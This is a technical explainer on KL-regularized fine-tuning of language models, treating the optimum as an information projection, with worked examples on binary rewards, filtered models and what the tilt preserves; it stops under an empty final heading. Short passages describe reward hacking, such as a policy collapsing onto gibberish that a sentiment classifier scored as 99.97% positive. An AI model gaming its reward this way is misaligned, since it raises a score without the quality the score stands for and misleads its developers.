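# KL-regularized fine-tuning as an information projection: what it preserves and what it loses

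## What does a KL penalty do when a language model is fine-tuned?

KL-regularized fine-tuning trains a language model to earn a high score, called the reward, while a penalty keeps its outputs statistically close to those of the original model. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks answers to mathematics problems. The penalty is on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The ideal result is the distribution nearest to the original model among all those that reach a given average reward. Mathematicians call this distribution an information projection.

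### A language model as a distribution over outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling one token, appending it and repeating the step produces an output y. The probability of the whole output is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

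A three-token answer with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Longer outputs have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, 200 tokens at 0.7 each give about 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats a language model as a distribution over complete sequences rather than individual tokens. In this view, fine-tuning moves probability from some outputs to others. The model being fine-tuned is the policy, π. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before that stage of training, and developers keep a frozen copy of it to compare with the policy.

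### The training methods

In pretraining, a network first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text well but often ignores instructions. Several methods then adapt it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of learning on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. The loss is −log π(y | x), summed over the tokens of the response (*RLSR*, 2025), so each step makes the supplied response more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

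Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs only judgements of outputs, not example answers to copy. People compare several outputs for one prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they prefer. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy so that its sampled outputs score higher.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps that loop but replaces the reward model with a checker, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known solution. The reward commonly has only two values, one for correct and one for incorrect, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

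*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this step. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each question (64 in the original experiments) and compares each reward with the group's average, so it doesn't require the extra value network that PPO trains. Outputs that score above the average become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable. When every output in a group scores the same, the group contributes almost nothing to the reward signal.

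Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that an ordinary classification loss on pairs of outputs can optimize the same KL-regularized objective as RLHF. Minimizing this loss raises the log probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

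### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions p and q over the same outputs,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words: draw outputs from p, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under p than under q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping p and q generally changes the answer.

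Take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, and a reference model that gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Suppose fine-tuning produces a policy that gives each answer half the time. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The gap looks modest here. It widens for policies that abandon an answer:

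| Policy's probabilities for A and B | KL(π‖π_ref), nats | KL(π_ref‖π), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.11 | infinite |

The even split and the near-abandonment of B are equally far from the reference model under KL(π_ref‖π), but under KL(π‖π_ref) the even split is five times as far as the near-abandonment. If the policy drops B altogether, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.11 nats and KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite. The two divergences differ because they average over different distributions. KL(π‖π_ref) averages over the policy's outputs, so an answer that the policy no longer produces drops out of the sum.

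KL(π‖π_ref) most heavily penalizes a policy for producing outputs that the reference model almost never produces. If the reference model gave B a probability of one in a million and the policy raised it to one half, KL(π‖π_ref) would be 6.2 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) would be only 0.69. Lambert gives the same intuition in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explaining that the penalty is large when the new model places substantial probability where the reference model places little.

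When KL measures distance from the reference model, KL(π‖π_ref) is the reverse KL and KL(π_ref‖π) is the forward KL. The same terms also describe fitting a policy to a target distribution p, where KL(π‖p) is reverse and KL(p‖π) is forward. SFT is an example of the forward case, since Lambert derives that its loss equals KL(p‖π) plus a constant that does not depend on the policy, where p is the distribution of the training data. Authors do not always use these terms for the same quantities, so the notation with both arguments is a safer guide than the names.

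### The objective

The KL-regularized objective, in the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, asks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where both terms are averages over prompts x from the training set, and the reward is also an average over outputs y that the policy samples. The penalty strength β is an exchange rate: it fixes how much reward must be gained to justify one nat of movement.

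In the example above, let B have a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0. The reference model averages a reward of 0.1 and has no penalty. The even split averages 0.5 and is 0.51 nats from the reference. Its net score is 0.45 with β = 0.1, well above the reference model's 0.1, but falls to −0.01 with β = 1, which is worse than leaving the model alone. For any β above zero, the best possible policy is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalized.

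A real model has too many possible outputs to sum over, so developers estimate the penalty from samples. They draw an output from the policy, compute its log probability under both models, and subtract. Since log probabilities add across tokens, the estimate splits into one term per token. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical implementation applies the reward once, at the end of the output, and the penalty at each token. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward, but *DeepSeekMath* added it directly to the GRPO loss, with β = 0.04.

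Some algorithms compare the policy with two older models at once, and the two comparisons are often confused. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains the difference. The KL term keeps the policy close to the frozen initial model, and it is the only one of the two that measures the total change since training began. A separate clipping rule compares the policy with the slightly older one that generated the current batch of samples, and limits how much a single update can gain by moving away from it.

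### From melodies to language models

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then froze a copy. They trained other copies with rewards for following rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often.

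The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero. A version trained on the rules alone drifted until its notes had an average log probability of −3.65 under the frozen network, about the same as choosing at random among the 38 available actions. All three versions that also used the frozen network's probabilities stayed higher, and listeners rated their melodies as more pleasing than the original network's.

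Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it to continue passages of fiction in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They fixed β at 0.1 for the news summaries and 0.03 for the Reddit summaries. For the style tasks, they used a controller that adjusted β during training to reach a target KL(π‖π_ref) of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, because runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values.

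OpenAI's later work on summarization and instruction following adopted the construction, which then became standard. Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026, but reports in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that some recent recipes for reasoning models and agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out.

### What the penalty is supposed to do

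A run by Ziegler and colleagues shows why developers wanted a KL penalty. They trained the policy to score highly on a sentiment classifier, with no KL term. In the published samples, the policy continued every passage with the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly", and the classifier scored such outputs as 99.97% positive. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, produced slightly more varied gibberish.

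In that run, the text stopped being English, the outputs became identical, and the score stopped tracking anything a reader would call positive. Developers credit the KL penalty with preventing all three failures, but each claim needs its own test because a penalty could prevent one failure and not another.

The claim about fluency and knowledge is the oldest. Jaques and colleagues wanted to improve a few properties of the melodies while keeping what the network had learned from real songs. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. An accident in their project shows how well the penalty can preserve fluency. A coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL term, but training still pulled the model toward natural language. Overnight, the model learned to answer any opening with sexually explicit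 text, yet its writing did not become gibberish. Fluency doesn't show that a model has kept its knowledge, though. A model can write faultless sentences after losing the ability to translate or to answer questions about a passage, and these early experiments did not test for such losses.

The claim about variety rests on a piece of algebra. The penalty splits into two parts:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's outputs

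The entropy term favours spreading probability over many outputs, and the other term favours outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. Korbak and colleagues point out that without these terms, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. That would happen even with a flawless reward and unlimited exploration, so better reward design cannot prevent it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the penalty as an entropy bonus that deters collapse to a single mode, and Rafailov and colleagues give it the same role. The penalty may still allow some loss of diversity, since the table above shows that a policy can discard an answer that the reference model gave a tenth of the time with a KL divergence of about 0.1 nats.

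The penalty is also said to limit reward hacking, which means raising the score that training optimizes without raising the quality it stands for. A reward model is trained on outputs of earlier models and can be badly wrong about text unlike those outputs. Stiennon and colleagues therefore used the penalty to keep the policy near familiar outputs, and Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit over-optimization of the reward model. According to Lambert, the symptoms when this protection fails include repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters.

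The argument assumes that the reward's errors lie far from the reference model, but they can also lie close to it. In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a network to write the chemical formulas of drug-like molecules. They found that it could exploit the reward with long chains of carbon atoms, so they had to add penalties by hand. Even then, the molecules were simpler than before, and an automatic measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. They suggest this was partly because carbon was already highly probable under the original network.

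### Which prompts count

The objective averages the KL penalty over only the training prompts. In *DeepSeekMath* these were about 144,000 questions related to two mathematics benchmarks, so the penalty measured drift on school and competition mathematics. The benchmarks the paper used to test the trained model on unfamiliar material were also mathematical.

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update made for one kind of question can change its answers to another. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, they applied the KL penalty on about 31,000 prompts from users of OpenAI's API, but the model still got worse on public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation. In response, they added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text, which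 the KL term did not cover.

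## In what sense is this fine-tuning a projection?

Projecting a point onto a line means finding the nearest point on the line. In KL-regularized fine-tuning, the reference model corresponds to the original point, the set of all distributions with a given average reward to the line, and KL divergence to squared distance. Fine-tuning is exactly this kind of projection for a single prompt when the search covers every possible distribution of outputs, including those that no network could represent. Restricting the search to real networks adds a further projection.

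### The tilted distribution

The best policy for the KL-regularized objective, as noted earlier, reweights the reference distribution by exp(reward/β). With λ = 1/β, its formula is

p_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z_λ, where Z_λ = Σ π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y))

This is the tilted distribution, which physicists call a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. At λ = 0 it equals the reference model, and as λ grows, probability moves toward outputs with high reward.

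To see why it is the best possible policy, measure how far an arbitrary policy π lies from it. Taking logarithms of the definition gives log p_λ(y) = log π_ref(y) + λ r(y) − log Z_λ. Averaging log π(y) − log p_λ(y) over the policy's outputs then gives

KL(π‖p_λ) = KL(π‖π_ref) − λ × (average reward of π) + log Z_λ

Multiplying by β and rearranging,

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z_λ − β KL(π‖p_λ)

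The left side is the training objective. On the right, β log Z_λ is the same for every policy, so raising the objective requires reducing KL(π‖p_λ). That divergence is zero when π equals p_λ and positive otherwise, so p_λ is the unique optimum.

In the earlier two-answer example, only B earns a reward and the reference model gives it a probability of 0.1. With β = 1, Z_λ is 0.9 + 0.1e = 1.172. The tilted distribution gives B a probability of 0.232 and scores log 1.172 = 0.159. The reference model is 0.059 nats from the tilted distribution, so it scores 0.159 − 0.059 = 0.1. The even split is 0.169 nats away, so it scores −0.01, as before.

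Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this optimum in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues gave the proof above in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), and also remarked that β had no clear meaning. The proof requires rewards to have an upper limit so that Z_λ is finite. It also helps that language models give every token a positive probability, since an output whose reference probability is zero would still have zero probability after multiplication.

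### Reward slices and the Pythagorean identity

A reward slice is the set of all distributions with average reward μ. Mixing two distributions in a slice produces another with the same average, so the slice is convex. Since KL(q‖π_ref) is strictly convex in q, at most one member of a slice can be nearest to the reference model. In *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, Csiszár (1975) named the nearest member of a convex set the I-projection.

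On a reward slice, the I-projection of the reference model is a tilted distribution. Choose λ so that p_λ has average reward μ, and let q be any distribution on the slice. Apply the formula for KL(π‖p_λ) to q, and then to p_λ itself:

KL(q‖p_λ) = KL(q‖π_ref) − λμ + log Z_λ

0 = KL(p_λ‖π_ref) − λμ + log Z_λ

The last two terms match, because q and p_λ have the same average reward. Subtracting one line from the other gives

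KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖p_λ) + KL(p_λ‖π_ref)

Every other distribution q on the slice is farther from the reference model π_ref than p_λ is, by exactly KL(q‖p_λ). Csiszár called this an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem. If we treat KL as squared length, q, p_λ and π_ref form a triangle with its right angle at p_λ.

The identity holds for a single reward and text of bounded length, because the number of possible outputs is then finite. Csiszár constructed a case where it fails, with infinitely many constraints on a continuous space.

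A developer would usually be happy to exceed the reward target. If q has an average reward μ_q above μ, the subtraction leaves an extra λ(μ_q − μ) on the right-hand side. When λ is positive, this term adds to q's distance, so p_λ is also the nearest distribution among all those whose average reward is at least μ.

Statisticians and control theorists knew most of this long before language models, and the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it, according to Dymetman (2026). *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman's paper, derives the projection, the Pythagorean identity and the optimum of the KL-regularized objective by rearranging one equation and using only the fact that KL is never negative.

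In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) applied the geometry directly to language models. They described the model they wanted by the averages of several features, for instance that every output should be about sports and half should mention a female character. Their target was the distribution nearest to GPT-2 that met all these conditions. This target has the same exponential form, with a separate λ for each feature, though λ goes to infinity for any condition that every output must meet.

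### Rewards of 0 and 1

With a checker that marks each answer right or wrong, simple formulas replace the sums over outputs. Let s be the reference model's success rate on the prompt. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the average reward of the tilted distribution, the λ that reaches a chosen average, and the KL cost:

μ = s e^λ / (1 − s + s e^λ)

λ = log [μ/(1 − μ)] − log [s/(1 − s)]

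KL(p_λ‖π_ref) = μ log (μ/s) + (1 − μ) log [(1 − μ)/(1 − s)]

The second formula means that the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^λ. The third is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability μ and one with probability s. This divergence depends only on the two success rates, not on the number of different answers.

Dymetman uses an example with five outputs, of which the first three are correct. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so s is 0.5. If the target is 90% correct, the odds of a correct output must rise from 1 to 9, so λ = ln 9 = 2.197 and β is 0.455. Each correct output gets nine times its old weight, and each wrong one keeps its old weight. The weights then add to 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 = 5, and dividing by 5 gives the new probabilities (0.18, 0.396, 0.324, 0.05, 0.05). Their KL divergence from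 the reference model is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.368 nats.

Another policy, q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05), is also right 90% of the time but gives the three correct answers equal probability. It is 0.415 nats from the reference model and 0.047 from the tilted distribution, and 0.415 = 0.047 + 0.368, as the Pythagorean identity requires. The table adds a policy that puts all its probability of a correct answer on the first output. The score is the average reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref), with β = 0.455.

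| Policy π | Average reward | KL(π‖π_ref), nats | KL(π‖p_λ), nats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.732 |
| Even over correct answers | 0.9 | 0.415 | 0.047 | 0.711 |
| One correct answer only | 0.9 | 1.817 | 1.448 | 0.073 |
| Reference model without its wrong answers | 1 | 0.693 | 0.105 | 0.685 |

The three policies in the middle have the same success rate, so they would score the same without the penalty. With the penalty, the policy that gives only one correct answer scores below the untrained reference model.

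Rejection sampling draws from the tilted distribution without any training. It samples an output from the reference model and keeps it if it is correct. A wrong output is kept with probability e^(−λ), here one in nine, and otherwise discarded and replaced with a new sample. Of every 100 draws, about 50 are correct and kept, along with 5.6 of the wrong ones, so 90% of the kept outputs are correct. Fine-tuning is meant to produce the same distribution with one draw per prompt.

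### The filtered model

As λ grows, the sampler keeps fewer wrong answers, and in the limit it keeps none. What remains is the filtered model, p*, which is the reference model conditioned on the output being correct:

p*(y) = π_ref(y)/s for correct outputs, and 0 for the rest

In the example, p* is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), the last row of the table. It is the I-projection of the reference model onto the slice with an average reward of 1. For any q that produces only correct outputs, the Pythagorean identity gives KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖p*) + log(1/s). Setting q = p* shows that the filtered model's KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/s), or 0.693 nats when the reference model succeeds half the time. Rejection sampling needs 1/s attempts on average to get a correct answer, so this divergence is the logarithm of the average number of attempts.

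At β = 0, all policies that give only correct answers tie. As Dymetman points out, any positive β breaks this tie. The optimum approaches p* as β shrinks toward 0.

As λ grows, KL(p*‖p_λ) falls to zero, but KL(p_λ‖p*) is infinite for every finite λ because p_λ still gives wrong answers some probability and p* gives them none. KL(π‖p*) is likewise infinite for any network π that gives every output positive probability, so a developer can't train such a network by minimizing it. KL(p*‖π) remains finite and can serve as an objective.

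### When a penalty and a reward target are equivalent

Developers usually choose β and accept the average reward that results, whereas the projection starts from an average reward and determines β. With an ideal optimizer, both approaches give the same model, because the slope of average reward against λ is the variance of the reward under p_λ. That variance is positive unless every output earns the same reward, so each average strictly between the lowest and highest possible rewards corresponds to exactly one λ. For averages above the reference model's own, λ is positive and β = 1/λ is a valid penalty strength. The average reaches the highest possible reward only in the limit as β approaches zero, as with the filtered model.

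The KL divergence also increases with λ, so limiting it selects a distribution from the same family. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to reach a chosen KL. With an ideal optimizer, fixing the corresponding β or average reward instead would have given the same policy.

This correspondence lets us interpret β as a rate. At the optimum, the KL divergence increases at the margin by λ nats per unit of average reward, so β is the marginal gain in average reward per nat. However, the success rate at a given β depends heavily on the reference model. The table shows what a 90% success rate requires for reference models of different strength.

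| Reference success rate | λ for 90% | β for 90% | KL cost at 90%, nats | KL cost of the filtered model, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 4.39 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 6.79 | 0.15 | 3.82 | 4.61 |

Dymetman argues that comparisons at a fixed β confound the target success rate with the strength of the reference model, and suggests fixing the success rate instead of β. A developer could estimate s from a batch of reference outputs and compute β from the formula for λ. There is no such formula for rewards with more than two values, but Khalifa and colleagues found λ numerically. They sampled outputs from the reference model, weighted each by exp(λ × feature), and adjusted λ until the feature's weighted average matched the target.

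In practice, β can be small on this scale. *DeepSeekMath* uses β = 0.04, which with a plain 0/1 reward would correspond to λ = 25 and multiply the odds of success by about 70 billion. The ideal policy would then be almost indistinguishable from the filtered model, even on questions that the reference model answers correctly only once in a million attempts. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the effective λ in that work was different.

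The equivalence between a KL limit and a KL penalty can fail when the search covers only some distributions. Suppose the reference model succeeds half the time and training can reach just two other policies, one with 70% success and a KL divergence of 0.3 nats from the reference, and one with 90% success and a divergence of 0.4 nats. A developer with a limit of 0.3 nats would choose the 70% policy. No penalty selects that policy, because it beats the reference model only if β is below 0.67 and beats the 90% policy only if β is above 2. This cannot happen when the search covers all distributions, because each additional unit of reward then requires a larger increase in KL divergence than the last.

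When several prompts share one β, each has its own tilted distribution and Z_λ but the same λ. With λ = ln 9, a prompt with a 50% reference success rate rises to 90%, and one with a 10% rate rises to 50%. Their average success rate is then 70%, with an average KL divergence from the reference of 0.44 nats. Raising each prompt separately to 70% would give an average divergence of 0.56 nats. The equivalent constraint is therefore on average reward across all training prompts, and the ideal policy can still do poorly on the hard ones.

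### From the target to a network

A formula for p_λ does not provide a model that can write text. As Khalifa and colleagues explain, the formula makes it easy to compare the probabilities of two complete outputs, since Z_λ cancels, but it offers no direct way to generate one. A language model has to choose each token before it knows how the output will end. For p_λ, the correct probability of the next token is

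π_ref(token | text so far) × V(text so far + token) / V(text so far)

where V is the average of exp(λ × reward) over all the ways in which the reference model might complete the text. For the filtered model, V becomes the chance that the reference model goes on to finish correctly. Suppose it opens a solution by method A 60% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those cases, and opens by method B 40% of the time and succeeds in 60% of them. Correct solutions then start with A 6% of the time and with B 24% of the time, so the filtered model must choose B with probability 0.8. To match the target exactly, a network would need such a forecast at every token.

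Real networks may be unable to represent the target distribution. Dymetman cites earlier results that, for some simple checkers, no standard autoregressive network can match the filtered model. The target is then outside the model class, the set of distributions that the network can represent.

The identity for the training objective holds for any policy, so the policy with the highest objective within a model class also has the lowest KL(π‖p_λ). This best reachable policy is therefore a second projection, of the target p_λ onto the model class. The target is itself the projection of the reference model onto a reward slice.

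The projection onto the model class lacks guarantees that the projection onto the slice has. The model class is not convex, because a single network generally can't reproduce a half-and-half mixture of the outputs of two networks of the same design. Several policies may tie for nearest to the target, the Pythagorean identity may not hold, and the best reachable policy may have a different average reward from p_λ. Training may also stop short of that policy. Dymetman therefore separates the misspecification gap, which comes from the limits of the model class, from the optimization gap, which comes from the training algorithm.

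In *The Information Geometry of RLHF*, Swamy (2025) also treats fitting a reward model to human comparisons as a projection of the preference data onto the set of available reward models, using forward KL. Reinforcement learning then projects the resulting target onto the policy class using reverse KL. DPO replaces both steps with one forward-KL projection of the preference data onto the policy class. Swamy notes that the two-step method and DPO may produce different policies.

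One can also fit a network by minimizing the forward KL, KL(p_λ‖π), which puts the target first. This is a moment projection, or M-projection, which Csiszár and Matúš (2003) study as the reverse I-projection in *Information Projections Revisited*. Khalifa and colleagues trained their policies this way, and supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target would also minimize the forward KL. Both directions lead to the target if the model class contains it, but otherwise they can lead to very different policies, as Dymetman demonstrates with a tiny model that predicts each token from the previous one.

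### Prior times evidence

The formula for p_λ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and renormalizing. In their paper on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence, so the tilted distribution is the posterior.

They shift the reward so that it is never positive, which lets the tilted distribution be read literally as a Bayesian posterior. With β = 1, exp(reward) then lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the tilted distribution is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The KL-regularized objective becomes the evidence lower bound, which variational inference maximizes to find the distribution in a manageable family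 that is nearest to the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that choosing the target distribution and approximating it are separate problems. Fine-tuning can therefore fail in two ways. The reward may define a distribution that nobody wants, or training may not approximate it well. A developer could check for the first problem without training by drawing samples from the target with a rejection sampler like the one above, provided that the reference model produces acceptable outputs often enough.

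They also claim, more strongly, that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Their evidence is that reward maximization degenerates without a KL term, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues works well and is not reinforcement learning. This supports choosing a distribution as the target. It is weaker evidence against the reward-maximizing view, because a KL penalty that only stabilized training would also improve results.

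Some alignment researchers defend that alternative. They think a model should usually give the answer that looks best given what it knows, and that the best answer is not random. If users want ten different suggestions, the reward should measure variety directly, since closeness to web text is a crude substitute. On this view, the KL penalty is an optimization aid that keeps the policy exploring and slows its change enough for the reward model to stay accurate on its outputs. Well-tuned PPO might achieve the same without a KL penalty, by limiting the size of each update.

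Defenders of the Bayesian reading reply that human feedback on difficult questions may never be reliable enough to maximize, in which case staying near existing data would be a lasting safeguard. They add that for a model meant to predict the world, conditioning the original predictions on feedback is the right operation whether or not a safeguard is needed. Both sides accept the algebra and disagree largely about the model's purpose. Someone who wants a decision-maker can accept that p_λ is the optimum and still regard its spread over many answers as a side effect.

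*Beyond RLHF* (2025) raises a statistical objection. In most of machine learning, a regularizer compensates for limited data, so its strength should fall toward zero as data accumulate. Letting β fall to zero here would make the ideal policy deterministic, which is undesirable in a language model, but a fixed β would keep limiting learning no matter how much data there was. With 0/1 rewards, letting β fall is less of a problem because the policy approaches the filtered model, which keeps all the correct answers. But if a learned reward model gives one output the top score, the policy does become deterministic.

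To fix this, the paper assumes that people's preferences reflect the probabilities of an ideal language model, so that the more probable of two answers is more likely to win a comparison. The learned reward is then a multiple of the ideal model's log probability, up to a constant. Minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to the ideal model gives an objective close to RLHF's, with an extra entropy term. In this account, the reference model is a convenient starting point and no longer helps define the target.

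Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their account, including that it gives little help with choosing β. They also could not explain why Bai and colleagues found that average reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π_ref). The tilted family partly explains this. For a small λ, the reward rises by about λ times its variance under the reference model, and KL(π‖π_ref) is about half of λ² times that variance. The gain is therefore close to the standard deviation of the reward multiplied by √(2 KL). If rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference model, this relation is exact for any λ. However, it describes ideal policies, and a policy in the middle of training need not be ideal.

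The Bayesian reading needs more care when a model acts in an environment. If the model queries a search engine partway through a task, the transcript includes text that the policy did not choose. Tilting whole transcripts by their reward would make lucky search results more common, which no policy can do. The identity for the objective still holds, and the best policy is still the one whose distribution over transcripts is nearest to the tilted distribution. But if the search results are partly random, even a network of unlimited capacity may be unable to match it.

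## What would an exact projection leave unchanged?

On a training prompt, the tilted distribution can still produce every output the reference model can, and it keeps the reference model's odds between outputs with equal rewards. Other properties can change, and how much depends on how closely they are related to the reward.

### Outputs with equal rewards

Dividing the formula for p_λ at one output by the same formula at another cancels Z_λ:

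p_λ(y) / p_λ(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] × exp(λ [r(y) − r(y′)])

When two outputs have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds stay the same, so the distribution within each reward level is unchanged. In the five-output example, the three correct outputs all become 1.8 times as probable, so their shares of all correct answers stay at 20%, 44% and 36%.

KL(π‖π_ref) is the sum of two terms, one for moving probability between reward levels and one for rearranging it within them. Rearranging probability within a level doesn't change the reward, so an exact projection leaves the relative probabilities within each level unchanged. The earlier policy that gave only one of the correct answers was 1.817 nats from the reference model. About 0.37 nats of this came from reaching its 90% success rate, and the other 1.45 came from abandoning two correct answers.

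Every output the reference model can produce stays possible, but its probability can still be astronomically small, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. With 0/1 rewards, the tilt multiplies the probability of a correct output by at most 1/s, where s is the reference model's success rate. If the reference model already succeeds half the time, a correct proof with a probability of 10⁻³¹ can at most double in probability.

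An exact projection preserves the odds between two outputs only if their rewards are equal. A checker often gives outputs the same reward, but a learned reward model rarely does. With β = 0.03, which Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by 28.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) tested this prediction in a toy problem with 100 possible actions. Two separate groups of 25 actions earned the same reward, and the starting policy slightly favoured one group. GRPO kept using both groups at every positive β tested. Self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees a correct answer and then guides the model's own attempts token by token, collapsed onto the favoured group at every β.

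The difference follows from their algebra. The ideal policy for self-distillation also tilts the reference distribution, but according to how much conditioning on a correct answer raises each output's log probability. That increase can differ between two correct outputs, so the method can widen the odds between them.

Keeping both groups in use is a weaker result than keeping their exact odds. The evidence from language models is also less direct. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and a KL penalty to find paths through graphs. The trained model used relatively few of the available kinds of route, but the reference model may already have favoured those routes. A direct test would compare the log probabilities of many correct outputs before and after training.

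### Properties related to the reward

Let f be any other property of an output, such as its length or whether it contains a true statement. Its average under the tilted distribution is the reference average of f × exp(λr), divided by Z_λ. Subtracting the original average gives

average of f under p_λ − average of f under π_ref = Cov(f, exp(λr)) / Z_λ

where the covariance is computed under the reference model. It is positive if f tends to be high where the reward is high, and negative if f tends to be low there.

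In the five-output example, let f be 1 for output 1, which is correct, and output 4, which is wrong, and 0 for the rest. The reference average of f is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35. The weight exp(λr) is 9 for correct outputs and 1 for wrong ones, so the reference average of f × exp(λr) is 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15. The covariance of f and exp(λr) is 1.15 − 0.35 × 5 = −0.6, and dividing by Z_λ = 5 gives a change of −0.12. The average of f falls from 0.35 to 0.23 overall but stays at 0.2 among correct outputs and 0.5 among wrong ones.

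For 0/1 rewards, the formula simplifies to

change in f = (μ − s) × (average of f among correct outputs − average among wrong ones)

Here μ is the success rate after the tilt. In the example, this is 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.12.

The same calculation shows when the projection preserves accuracy. Suppose a model answers a history question politely half the time, and the reward is 1 for a polite answer and 0 otherwise. If its polite and blunt answers are equally accurate, making it more polite does not affect accuracy. But if 75% of the polite answers and 85% of the blunt ones are right, raising the share of polite answers to 90% lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 76%. Accuracy falls even though the projection is exact and the reward measures politeness correctly.

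With more than two reward levels, the average of f can change even if f is uncorrelated with the reward. For example, if three equally likely outputs have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and f holds only for the middle one, the correlation is zero. But with λ = ln 3, the weights become 1, 3 and 9, and the average of f falls from 0.33 to 0.23. The average of f stays the same at every λ only if it is the same at every reward level.

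*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses the derivative form of the formula. As λ increases, the average of f changes at a rate equal to the covariance of f with the reward under the current tilted distribution. This rate can change sign, so a property that improves under a light tilt may get worse under a heavier one.

### What a KL limit guarantees

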